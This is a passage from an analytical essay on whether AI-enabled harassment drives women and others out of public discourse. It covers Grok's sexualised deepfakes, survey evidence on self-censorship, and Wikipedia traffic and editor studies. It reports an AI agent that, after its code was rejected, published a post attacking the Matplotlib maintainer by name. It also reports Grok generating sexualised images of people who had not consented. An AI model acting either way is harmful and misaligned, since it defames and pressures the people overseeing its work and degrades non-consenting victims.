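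Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the output, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, whereas the newspaper's total works out at about 20,400 an hour. Either Oh picked a quiet day or she captured only part of what Grok posted. Her number is probably best read as a minimum for that day.

CCDH's estimate of sexualised images of children is less precise than its main estimate. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty.

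AFP noted that CCDH didn't say how many of the people pictured had consented. None of the four estimates gives the number of women involved, either. The same 1.8 million images could show 1.8 million women once each, which would frighten a lot of people a little, or 18,000 women a hundred times each, which might drive several thousand of them offline.

### Testing the restrictions

On X itself, AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14. X only announced its wider block on January 14, so the subscriber limit or some unannounced change may have caused much of the drop.

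*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations from Grok's app and website on January 19, and that an "overwhelming" majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, made its own request a day later, Grok refused and replied that users could no longer reliably get such images.

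Nine Reuters reporters tested that more thoroughly, using photos of themselves and one another. They told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 attempts at the end of the month. With so few attempts, the drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request the reporters sent, so other companies had evidently found a way to prevent this.

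In the largest later check, Fontana and colleagues collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27. About 50,000 of these included an image made by Grok that they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,000 as containing sexualised images of real people that a user had explicitly asked for. One of the researchers then reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the roughly 50,000. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the share is 2.94%.

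The 53% and 3% figures do not show that abuse fell, because Bouchaud counted anyone in minimal attire, regardless of who requested the image or why, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a real target. Fontana and colleagues also had no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank.

About 86% of the confirmed conversations targeted a single person, and about 81% of the targets looked feminine. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, but this figure is rough because the AI model that assigned people to roles agreed with human judges only 52% of the time. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Banning them would have reduced the count by that much, but a woman deciding whether to post a photo would have had no way of knowing they were gone.

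In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's platform.

### Who left X

All of these numbers are output metrics. Fontana and colleagues state that they did not measure what victims went through after the images appeared. Nobody seems to have published a count of the women who left X, locked their accounts or took down photos because of Grok. The closest evidence is a Common Sense Media survey, which wasn't about Grok, in which some American teenagers who worried about deepfakes said they had made their accounts private.

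Outsiders would struggle to produce such a count. X turned down a request for data from Fontana and colleagues, and Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into the same problem. X could presumably see who had closed or locked an account. Its head of product announced in a post on January 6 that engagement was the highest in X's history, but that total doesn't show who left.

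Some departures from X were public. In *If women quit X because of Grok's deepfake nudes, the predators win*, Petter lists the British House of Commons women and equalities committee, which stopped using X for its communications, and women's organisations including Solace and Women's Aid Ireland. In *MPs quit X over sexualised images and 'misogyny'*, Slade names three members of parliament who left, including herself, but doesn't describe any of them as a target.

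The MPs' departures look more like protests than silencing. In Hirschman's terms, they used exit and voice together, because they left and told the press why. They can still speak in parliament and on other sites. Simply counting closed accounts would put an MP's boycott in the same category as a woman deleting everything because she was scared.

Other people stop posting without giving a reason. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, stopped posting on X after January 8, and his office would not say whether this was deliberate, according to Newswav's *Labour's first 'Twitter tsar' says ministers should get off 'cesspit' X immediately*. If reporters can't establish his reason, researchers will struggle to infer the motives of thousands of strangers from their account histories.

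Petter, a journalist, decided to stay on X. She argues that if every woman deletes her account, the platform will become an echo chamber for abusers, and she suspects the abuse will escalate as more women leave. She predicts the opposite of the pattern in which abuse falls because its targets have left. Both could happen at different times, depending on whether the attackers look for new targets or lose interest.

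### An MP who stayed

Jess Asato, a Labour MP who campaigns for tougher laws against this kind of abuse, told parliament that someone had digitally "stripped [her] into a bikini" without her consent, as Newswav's *Labour MP baffled government still uses X* reports. An AI-generated video also showed someone drugging her with chloroform in preparation for rape. *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis* (Posetti and Williams, 2026) describes the video but doesn't name the system that made it.

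Asato kept speaking publicly. She posted about the images on X on January 6 and announced there in June that she was suing xAI, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). By any measure of exit, the attack failed. But no one has compared her posts before and after it, so she may have become more careful in ways that don't show, such as which photos she shares. She is also an unusual target because the abuse concerned the subject she campaigns on, which gave her more to talk about. An MP who works on farm subsidies would have had less reason to keep discussing it.

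The philosophy lecturer Daisy Dixon had a more mixed reaction. Grok users made sexualised images of her, and as these spread she felt a "desire to hide", she told AFP (*UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images*, 2026). By January 23 she was giving interviews, and said that rage had largely replaced the fear. A researcher who asked her in the first few days might have counted her as silenced, but would not have done so three weeks later, so any count of people who leave public discourse has to specify how long someone must be gone.

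Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, also spoke out about Grok images of her, some of which she said depicted her as a minor. She told Nolan that X then removed her verified status without notice. If so, the platform itself penalised her for complaining, which can silence people in a different way from fear of attackers, though it didn't silence her either.

The same article by Posetti and Williams describes a journalist who did leave. She worked in India and told them that repeated online attacks had pushed her to resign. She then ran so short of money that she lived on rice porridge. Her case is similar to the invented reporter's, but worse. It shows that online abuse can drive someone out of her job and out of public discourse. However, Posetti and Williams don't say that the attackers used AI, and the case can't be counted as a harm from AI systems without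 knowing what they used.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

Grok's users decided whom to attack, but in February 2026 an AI *agent* may have made that decision without a person. An agent is a system that carries out long series of actions, such as writing code and publishing posts, with little supervision.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers review changes that others propose to the code. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought was plainly the work of an AI. Shambaugh rejected it because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says writing up the task took him longer than doing it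 would have.

The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name and linked to it under the rejected proposal. It had gone through his earlier contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, and claimed that he wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". The agent later posted an apology but kept proposing code to other projects.

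Shambaugh responded with a series of blog posts. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog. This is only his impression, so the fraction shouldn't be given much weight. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that an AI had made up, the second time within days that AI-generated falsehoods about him had been published. It withdrew the article and admitted the mistake.

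The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The agent ran on models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were unhappy, the operator told it to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the post appeared. The operator's apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

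The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back when right, support free speech and not be an "asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone.

It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds of that at 75%, with a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He thinks the agent probably acted alone because:

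- it was active for 59 hours without a break,
- it produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have,
- its style was very different from the operator's.

However, the operator is anonymous, has not released full activity logs and could have sent instructions at any point. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* urges caution about agents in general, because much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from humans. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case with the word "allegedly".

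Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy hardly matters to the rest of us, because personal attacks now take little effort either way. That is right about the danger to targets, but the degree of autonomy matters more for working out who could have prevented the attack. Banning malicious users might have helped if the operator ordered it, but if nobody did, only the agent's design or closer supervision could have stopped it.

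The attempt to pressure Shambaugh failed. Matplotlib didn't accept the code, and the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile. Shambaugh wrote more in public than he otherwise would have, and Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* still described him as a maintainer months later. Only the incident itself was counted. Nobody checked whether other volunteers who read about it censored themselves, either by approving agents' code to avoid trouble or by quietly giving up reviewing.

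### From cases to rates

Case reports can establish that AI-enabled harassment happens. Grok's users sexualised strangers' photos on an enormous scale, and at least one target wanted to hide. But none of the named people was driven out for good by an AI-made attack. The closest match is someone calling herself Miss Kitty, who commented under one of Shambaugh's posts that she had just deleted a social media page because a stalker had set 300 bots on her. No one has verified her story, and the bots may not have used generative AI. The only record of her exit is a paragraph in that comment section, whereas the press widely covered the case of Shambaugh, who stayed.

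News coverage can give a misleading rate of departure if reporters are more likely to interview women who stayed in public discourse than women who left, or the reverse. Suppose 1,000 women find fake images of themselves and 300 leave public discourse. If reporters interview 5% of those who stayed but only 1% of those who left, they will speak to 35 women who stayed and 3 who left. The apparent rate of departure would be about 8%, when the real figure is 30%. If reporters instead looked for dramatic departures and interviewed 10% of those who left and 1% of those who stayed, the apparent rate would be 81%.

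Even the true figure of 300 would not be the number of women the images drove out, because people who had never been targets, including the MPs, were also leaving X in January 2026. If 250 out of 1,000 similar women who had not been targeted left in the same weeks, being a target would explain only about 50 of the 300 departures. But some of those 250 may have left because they saw the fake images Grok made of other women, and the comparison would not count their departures as caused by Grok.

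## What targets and bystanders report in surveys

Unlike case reports, surveys can show how common silencing is, because they put the same question to hundreds of people, most of whom no journalist would ever interview. They are also the most direct way to find self-censorship. The invented reporter's colleague could say in a questionnaire that he had dropped a subject out of fear, which nobody could tell from reading his posts. Researchers would then have to rely on his honesty and on how well he understands his own motives.

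### The UN Women survey

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of people who work in journalism, human rights and other public communication. It ran in five languages from August 27 to November 13, 2025. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller et al., 2025) reported how many of the women surveyed had faced online violence, which covers harassment, threats, hate speech and the sharing of private images or addresses. A second brief, also titled *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams et al., 2026), reported how the women had reacted.

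Both briefs cover 641 women in 119 countries. Of these women, 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work. In response to such violence, 41% said they censored themselves on social media and 19% said they did so at work.

| | Self-censor on social media | Self-censor at work | Report AI-assisted abuse | Report deepfakes or manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 45% | 22% | 19% | 5% |
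| Human rights defenders and activists | 43% | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Writers and other public communicators | 50% | 26% | 30% | 10% |
| All women | 41% | 19% | 24% | 6% |

Women could choose more than one profession, and a woman who chose two is counted in both rows. This is probably why the overall rate of self-censorship is lower than the rate in any single profession.

Self-censorship may be more common among the targets of abuse than these percentages suggest. Only 75% of the 354 women journalists in the sample had experienced online violence at work, but 351 answered the question about how they react to it. About 159 of those 351 said they censored themselves on social media. If all 159 had experienced online violence at work, the rate among journalists who had experienced it was about 60%.

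How the organisers recruited respondents could push the figures in the other direction. They used *purposive sampling*, which means seeking out people who fit the subject, and *snowball sampling*, in which those people pass the survey on. They sent it through trusted networks, including groups that work on journalists' safety and gender equality. This helped keep out fake responses, a real risk for a survey on this topic, but it also favoured women already in touch with organisations that deal with abuse.

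Surveys, like news coverage, can give a distorted picture when some people are more likely to be heard than others. If women who censor themselves were twice as likely to answer as women who don't, a true self-censorship rate of 30% would appear as 46%. Women with nothing to report may also have been more likely to give up partway. The organisers received 1,588 valid responses, but only 874 people answered all the key questions. Posetti and colleagues say the results are "not generalizable", although they think many of the patterns may apply more widely.

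The 874 people included 210 men, but the two briefs give results only for women. They therefore don't show whether men react differently.

Some of the silence may also have come from police advice. Among women who had reported online violence to the police, 24% said officers had made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects. A woman who follows such advice has still been driven out of the debate by abuse, but a better police response might have kept her in it.

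### From 30% to 45% in five years

The most striking result is the rise in the share of women journalists who said they censored themselves on social media, from 30% of 714 in 2020 to 45% of 351 in 2025. The second brief calls this a 50% increase, which is correct in relative terms, but the absolute increase is 15 percentage points. The organisers modelled the 2025 survey on the 2020 survey of journalists, which UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, drew on for a study called *The Chilling*.

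Posetti and colleagues found that the difference was statistically significant. Two random samples from an unchanged population would show a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries. But neither sample was random, and they were different groups of women, although they may partly overlap because the organisers invited some of the 2020 participants back. The comparison doesn't follow individual women, so it can't show that any of them became quieter.

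The reported rate of self-censorship could rise because the mix of respondents changed, even if no one changed her behaviour. Suppose 60% of women journalists censor themselves in dangerous countries and 20% do elsewhere. If a quarter of the sample comes from dangerous countries, the overall rate is 30%. If that share grows to five-eighths, the rate rises to 45%. Comparing rates within each country, or at least each region, would help rule this out.

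If the rise is real, it probably isn't because many more women became targets. The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence was 73% in 2020 and 75% in 2025, a difference that was not significant. The attacks may have become more frightening, since the share who linked online violence to offline abuse, such as stalking or assault, went from 20% to 42%. Or journalists may be behaving as they did before, but more of them now think of leaving a subject alone as "self-censorship".

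### How much of it involved AI

The survey asked women whether, "to the best of your knowledge", any online violence they had experienced involved AI. Of the 558 who answered, 23.8% (about 133 women) said yes.

Many of the women could only guess whether AI was involved. The invented reporter's editor received thousands of differently worded complaints, and nobody could have told from any one of them that a chatbot wrote it, so a woman in the reporter's position might well answer no. Another woman might blame AI for abuse from a crowd of real people with new accounts. A deepfake is easier to recognise, but only 6% of the women reported "deepfakes or manipulated images/video", and some of those could have been made with ordinary photo editing. At least 90 or so of the 133 women must therefore have meant some other kind of AI-assisted abuse, which the briefs don't specify.

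Neither brief breaks down self-censorship by whether the abuse involved AI. If the 41% applies to all 641 women, about 263 censored themselves on social media. Based on the published totals, that group could include all 133 women who reported AI-assisted abuse or none of them. Comparing professions doesn't help much either, because journalists were the least likely to report AI-assisted abuse but slightly more likely than human rights defenders to censor themselves.

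Even a breakdown would not show whether AI caused women to censor themselves. Suppose that 55% of the women who reported AI-assisted abuse censored themselves and 37% of the others did, which would give the published average of 41%. The 18-point gap might exist without AI, because women who receive AI-made abuse may also receive more of every other kind. A fairer comparison would match women who had experienced similar amounts of abuse, with and without AI. The organisers plan a longer report that looks more closely at AI-assisted violence.

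### Teenagers who fear deepfakes

Most of the women in the UN survey had already been targets. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) is more useful for studying bystanders, because it asked American teenagers how they had reacted to the possibility of an attack. The communications agency Burson surveyed 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 for the report between November 21 and December 9, 2025.

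About 67% of the teenagers surveyed were at least somewhat worried that someone would depict them in a deepfake without their consent, including 71% of girls and 62% of boys. Of the 586 who had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, 11% had seen such content of themselves, which is about 64 teenagers, or 5% of the whole sample. Some of them may have made the images themselves.

Common Sense Media then asked the 882 worried teenagers how the worry had changed what they did online. Journalists can easily misreport a percentage of worried teenagers as a percentage of all teenagers, so the table gives both. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

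| Because of the worry, they… | Of the 882 who were worried | Of all 1,314 |
|---|---|---|
| Take more care over the photos and videos they post of themselves | 38% | 26% |
| Made their social media accounts private | 30% | 20% |
| Post photos and videos of themselves less often | 23% | 15% |
| Stopped posting photos and videos of themselves | 14% | 9% |
| Deleted some or all of their social media accounts | 9% | 6% |

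The last row is the closest to exit. Teenagers could choose the answer "I deleted some or all of my social media accounts", so a girl who closed one of her four accounts counts the same as a girl who left social media altogether. The report's summary describes the teenagers who chose this answer as having deleted accounts "entirely", while Fowler, in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, writes that nearly one in ten worried teenagers "has deleted an account outright". The survey also didn't establish how many of them later opened new accounts.

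The sample was better than UN Women's for estimating how common these reactions are. Burson set minimum numbers for some groups, such as Black and LGBTQ+ teenagers, and weighted the results to match census figures for age, gender, race and region. Common Sense Media calls the survey nationally representative. However, Burson recruited through panels that people choose to join, and weighting can't correct for every difference between families who join and those who don't. The stated margin of error, 2.7 percentage points, matches the textbook formula for a simple random sample of 1,314, which doesn't cover errors from who joined the panels.

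Supreet Mann, who led the research, thinks the findings may understate how common AI sexual content is, because teenagers may not want to admit things that would alarm adults. Teenagers in later focus groups thought the figures were about right or too low. But there were only ten of them, and the moderators had shown them the figures first.

These results fit the idea that people estimate their own risk from what happens to others. But a teenager who stops posting selfies hasn't necessarily left public debate. Making an account private is closer to a precaution (C in the decision rule), and she may still argue about politics under a cartoon avatar. The survey questions were mostly about pictures and accounts, so the results don't show whether such teenagers also stopped giving opinions.

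Both surveys ended before late December 2025, when people began using Grok on X to digitally undress women in large numbers, so neither can show how people reacted. If Common Sense Media repeated its questions with a similar sample, it could compare the new answers with a rare set of figures from just before this began.

### People in politics

Surveys of politicians report even higher rates of changed behaviour. Women for Election's *A threat to gender equity and democratic representation* surveyed Australian women in or near politics and found that 89% had experienced online abuse or intimidation related to their political participation and 82% had changed their behaviour because of it. Michael West Media's *Female politicians facing ‘deadly trajectory’ of abuse* (2026) adds that 58% had limited their social media use, 36% had increased their security and 34% had taken time away from public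 life or campaigning.

Women's Agenda's *Women silenced* (2026) reports that the survey had 110 respondents, about half of whom held elected office. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Women for Election is also campaigning for stronger protections against online abuse, so women who consider the abuse serious may have been more willing to take part.

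About 65% of the women had "experienced or witnessed" AI-generated abuse. This figure isn't comparable to UN Women's 24%, which covers only abuse the respondent experienced herself. If one well-known politician is deepfaked, dozens of her colleagues could answer yes because they saw it. Women for Election also found that 94% of respondents believed online abuse was discouraging capable women from entering politics. They may be right, but this figure counts opinions about other women and doesn't measure how many have stayed out.

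*An Early Leak in the Pipeline*, by Höhmann and Bailer of the University of Basel, surveyed people at an earlier stage of political life, members of the youth wings of Swiss political parties. Men and women reported attacks about equally often, but women received many more sexist and sexualised comments, such as ones questioning their competence because of their gender (University of Basel, *Online abuse pushes women out of politics*, 2025). Women were also more likely to call abuse an obstacle to their political work or a reason to leave politics. Many said they had become more cautious on social media, and some avoided political statements altogether.

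This is one of the few surveys here that compares men and women directly, and the result suggests that counting attacks is not enough. In the decision rule, p may be similar for both sexes while H is higher for women. Women may also simply be more willing to admit that abuse affects them. Bluewin's *Online hate drives young women out of politics* (2025) reports that only 175 people took part and that the participation rate was rather low. The researchers consider the sample representative of the youth parties' mix of political views, but not necessarily of their gender balance.

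Höhmann and Bailer contrast these young women with more senior women politicians, whom online abuse doesn't seem to deter. The selection hypothesis predicts this pattern, since the people most easily driven out would have left before reaching senior positions.

HateAid's *Under attack & abandoned* (2025) presents a German survey of 1,114 politically active people, conducted by the Technical University of Munich. The sample was not representative. Among those who had experienced digital abuse, 66% of women and 53% of men had made changes such as cutting back their presence on social media or altering the tone and content of their posts, according to idw, a science news service. In a survey of Swiss local politicians described by Swissinfo, the equivalent figure among people who had experienced an attack was 43%.

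The figures of 82% in Australia and 43% in Switzerland can't be compared directly to judge how easily politicians are silenced, because the surveys measured different things and reached different mixes of people. The Australian figure includes any change of behaviour, such as buying a security camera, while the Swiss one covers only online habits. The percentages are most useful within a single survey, where everyone answered the same question.

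### People who have already left

Surveys of people in public life usually start from a list of people who are still in it, so they can miss those who have left. Party members who resigned last year don't get the party's email about the survey, and a journalist who has left the profession may not belong to the networks that passed on UN Women's survey.

Survivorship bias can make self-censorship appear to fall while silencing gets worse. If 360 of 800 women journalists censor themselves (45%) and 100 of the 360 then quit because of abuse, a new survey of the 700 who remain would put the rate at 37%.

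Some researchers do look for the people who left. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spoke to 23 women who were current or former members of parliament for *Experiences of online hate and abuse among women in politics* (2025). Researchers can learn from so few people what abuse is like, but not how often it ends a career.

In the Swiss survey of local politicians, those who quit mainly cited a lack of time and a feeling that they had little influence, although violence was a factor for some. We therefore can't assume that everyone who leaves after experiencing abuse does so because of it. But a former councillor may also find it easier to say that she was too busy than that she was scared. The reasons can overlap too, since dealing with threats takes time away from council work.

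People who were deterred from ever joining public discourse are even harder to survey, because no list of them exists. Transforming Society describes seven online focus groups with 37 women aged 18 to 35 who were considering entering politics. Such groups can show how much abuse weighs on the decision, but they leave out women who had ruled out politics years earlier, perhaps after seeing someone else abused.

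### What people mean by self-censorship

Respondents to the UN Women survey could tick "I self-censor on social media" without saying what they had held back or how often. The total would therefore count a woman who no longer jokes about football the same as one who is withdrawing from investigative reporting. An Indian environmental journalist who took part wrote that she and others had begun to withdraw from such reporting, after thousands of WhatsApp messages called her a traitor and political activists confronted her relatives.

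Some of what people call self-censorship is also harmless or even good. The Swiss researchers found that many young women think about their posts for longer, which might mean deleting a fair criticism of their party leader or checking a statistic.

A narrower question would be easier to interpret, such as how many times in the past 30 days someone wrote a post about public affairs but didn't publish it because she expected abuse. Researchers could also ask this of people who hadn't experienced abuse, since nearly everyone holds back sometimes.

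Asking people why they held back is less reliable than asking whether they did. A politician who was already tired of social media may sincerely blame abuse for her departure because she remembers it best. Researchers can avoid asking for reasons by running experiments that show abuse to a randomly chosen group and not to others.

### Considering it and doing it

Many of the most alarming survey figures are about thoughts of leaving. Half of the women in the Australian survey said abuse had made them question whether they would run for office again. In the German survey, 49% of the women who had experienced digital abuse had at least occasionally considered turning down a position that might expose them to heavy attacks, compared with 30% of the men. Among these women, 22% had considered giving up political work entirely, compared with 10% of the men.

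Politicians can consider leaving office without doing so. After Helen Blackburn, the mayor of Bundaberg in Queensland, announced her council's budget, someone used AI to make a series of *South Park*-style parodies that humiliated her. One featured the Grim Reaper, and a commenter wrote that two bullets would "sort it out". Blackburn has thought about resigning and is among those who question whether to run again, but she was still mayor when she spoke to the Australian news agency AAP in August 2026. She had also faced online abuse since 2020, so even if she does resign, it would be hard to say how much the AI parodies contributed.

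The Basel figures have a similar problem. The university's press release says that online attacks lead some young women to withdraw from politics, but the people who answered still belonged to a party's youth wing. They may have withdrawn from some activities, or they may only have expected to withdraw.

Researchers could test whether these doubts predict departures by checking later what people did. Suppose 55 of the 110 Australian women question whether they will run again and 55 don't, and at the next election 25 of the first group and 15 of the second don't run. The doubts would have some predictive value, but 30 of the 55 doubters would still have run, and only about 10 of the 25 absences would be more than expected from the other group's rate. Some studies of sitting legislators find no effect of online hostility on whether women leave, which is a good reason not to count every doubt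 as a departure.

### Hiding individual answers

People who went quiet out of fear may not want to admit it. Many reporters take pride in standing up to threats, and a politician who says that threats work might invite more of them. A *list experiment* lets people answer without revealing anything about themselves individually. The researcher divides respondents at random into two groups and gives the first group four statements, such as:

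- I have changed my profile picture in the past year.
- I follow a sports team online.
- I have muted a group chat.
- I have posted a restaurant review.

Each person reports how many of the statements are true, but not which ones. The second group gets the same four statements plus a fifth, "I have decided not to post something because I feared abuse."

Suppose the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.4. Because the researcher assigned people at random, the four harmless statements should average about 2.1 in both groups. The extra 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, so about 30% of the second group counted it as true. Nobody can tell which people did, because an answer of 3 could refer to any three statements. Someone who answers 5 does reveal that they counted the fifth statement, so researchers try to include at least one harmless statement that few people would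 count.

If only 20% of similar people said, when asked directly, that they had held back out of fear, the 10-point difference would suggest that some of them were hiding it.

List experiments give respondents this privacy but produce much less precise estimates. If 30% of a random sample of 641 women said yes to a direct question, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points. In a list experiment with the same number of women and a typical amount of variation in their answers, it would be about 15 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 45%. Reducing the margin to 3.5 points would take about 12,000 women. With only 110 respondents, as in the Australian survey, the margin would be about 37 points, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

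UN Women and Common Sense Media both asked their questions directly. There seems to be no published study of whether online abuse silences people that uses a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them. One could be worth running in a large general survey, where 12,000 respondents is realistic. It would be better at uncovering hidden fear than at correcting exaggeration, because a woman who wants the results to look serious can add one to her count as easily as she can exaggerate when asked directly.

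## What records of behaviour show

Survey respondents can misremember or hide what they did. Page views, edits, comments and election filings don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, so researchers can use them to check whether people went quiet. These records don't show motives, though, so researchers have to infer from timing and comparisons whether an attack contributed to someone's silence.

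### Readers who stayed away

The best-known attempt to find a chilling effect in traffic data concerns government surveillance, not harassment. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) asked whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious.

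The US Department of Homeland Security has a list of words that its analysts look for on social media. Penney took the words listed under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles in English. Readers opened these more than 81 million times from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests mild reluctance.

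Average views fell from 2.78 million a month before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. A slow decline that had nothing to do with Snowden could produce the same result, so Penney used an *interrupted time series*. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

monthly views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since + error

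Here a is the starting level and b is the monthly growth before the event. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so c is the sudden change. "Months since" counts the months after the event, so d is the change in monthly growth.

The article on Hamas distorted the results because it drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, during fighting in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without it, the fitted line starts at 2.29 million views and rises by about 41,400 a month. The line then drops by about 694,000 in June 2013 and falls by about 26,100 a month after that. With the article included, the sudden drop is larger, but the change in slope is no longer statistically significant. Leaving the article out is reasonable, since the fighting explains the spikes, but the evidence for a *lasting* chill depends on leaving it out.

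Penney ran the same model on articles that should not have worried anyone and on English Wikipedia as a whole. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the published figures.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | −34% | Yes |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | −24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | −26% | Yes |
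| 23 on domestic security agencies and similar topics | −19% | Yes |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | −2% | No |
| 26 of the most popular | −7% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

The 15% drop across English Wikipedia matters most because, if the terrorism articles would have lost 15% anyway, the Snowden leaks can explain only about 10 percentage points of their 25% drop. The 19% drop for the security articles is also a problem for Penney's argument. Penney calls it not significant, but the published regression table gives a p-value of 0.010. Penney also adjusted for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, which can make estimates look more certain than they are. This adjustment helps the argument, because the drop for security articles shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the drop for the 30 terrorism articles stayed at 25%.

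### A dispute over the date

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used Penney's analysis as evidence. The US Department of Justice asked a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that Penney had fixed the break at June 2013 instead of using the data to find when views began to fall. Of the 48 articles, 35 had their busiest month before May 2013. Total views, excluding the Hamas article, peaked in April, when the Boston Marathon bombing led readers to the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate.

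Suppose an article's monthly views, in thousands, are 10, 12, 14, 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8. They peak in the fourth month and then fall steadily by 2 a month. If a researcher puts the break at the sixth month, the best-fitting line through the first five months rises by 1.2 a month and predicts 16.8 for the sixth. The real figure is 12, so the model shows a sudden drop of 4.8 that never happened. When Salzberg moved Penney's break one month earlier, the model seemed to show a peak in April and a reversal in May.

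In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that June was the right month to test because the leaks came out then, and that trying many dates until one fits can easily mislead. Penney then compared break dates by leaving out one month at a time, fitting the model to the other months and checking how well it predicted the missing one. A June break did better than one in March, April or May in 46 of 48 comparisons. Most of the comparisons reused the same articles, so they were not independent, but they do count against the Boston explanation.

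Salzberg's count of early peaks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a news story could give an article its busiest month in 2012 and readers could still be scared off in June 2013. Salzberg's criticism of the comparison groups is stronger. Before Snowden's leaks, views of the terrorism articles were rising, while views of the infrastructure articles were falling and the other two groups had no clear trend. These differences make the comparison groups a poor basis for estimating how views of the terrorism articles would have changed without the leaks.

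The two also disagreed about how long the effect lasted. Salzberg added data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found many months in which average views were back near their earlier peak. Penney replied that the older and newer counts weren't comparable because only the newer ones included mobile phones. The objection is fair, but it leaves the claim of a long-term chill without support beyond August 2014. The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court denied Wikimedia's petition, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

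Some readers probably stayed away in June 2013, though perhaps far fewer than the headline drop suggests. A study of harassment that used this method would have the same problems with dates and comparison groups. It would also need to count people, because a drop of ten page views could mean that one person stopped reading ten articles or that ten people each stopped reading one.

### Wikipedia editors after a toxic comment

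A study of Wikipedia's editors comes much closer to measuring exit after abuse, because it follows individuals. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) analysed 20 years of comments on user talk pages in the six busiest language editions. There were 57 million comments in all, on pages belonging to 8.5 million editors. The data included comments that were later deleted. Other people use these pages to leave messages for a particular editor, so it is clear whom a comment is aimed at.

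Smirnov and colleagues used Perspective API to find the toxic comments, counting a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six attributes. Their study therefore also tests the assumption in Perspective's definition of toxicity that people tend to leave after receiving such comments.

For each editor who had received at least one toxic comment, the researchers picked one at random and counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before and after it. They did the same for comparison editors who had received an ordinary comment, and subtracted one change from the other:

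difference = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after ordinary − before ordinary)

Suppose editors in both groups are active on 20 of the 100 days before the comment. Afterwards, those who received a toxic comment are active on 17 days and the others on 18.2. The first group lost 3 active days and the second lost 1.8, so the toxic comment is associated with an extra loss of 1.2 active days. The actual result for English is about this size.

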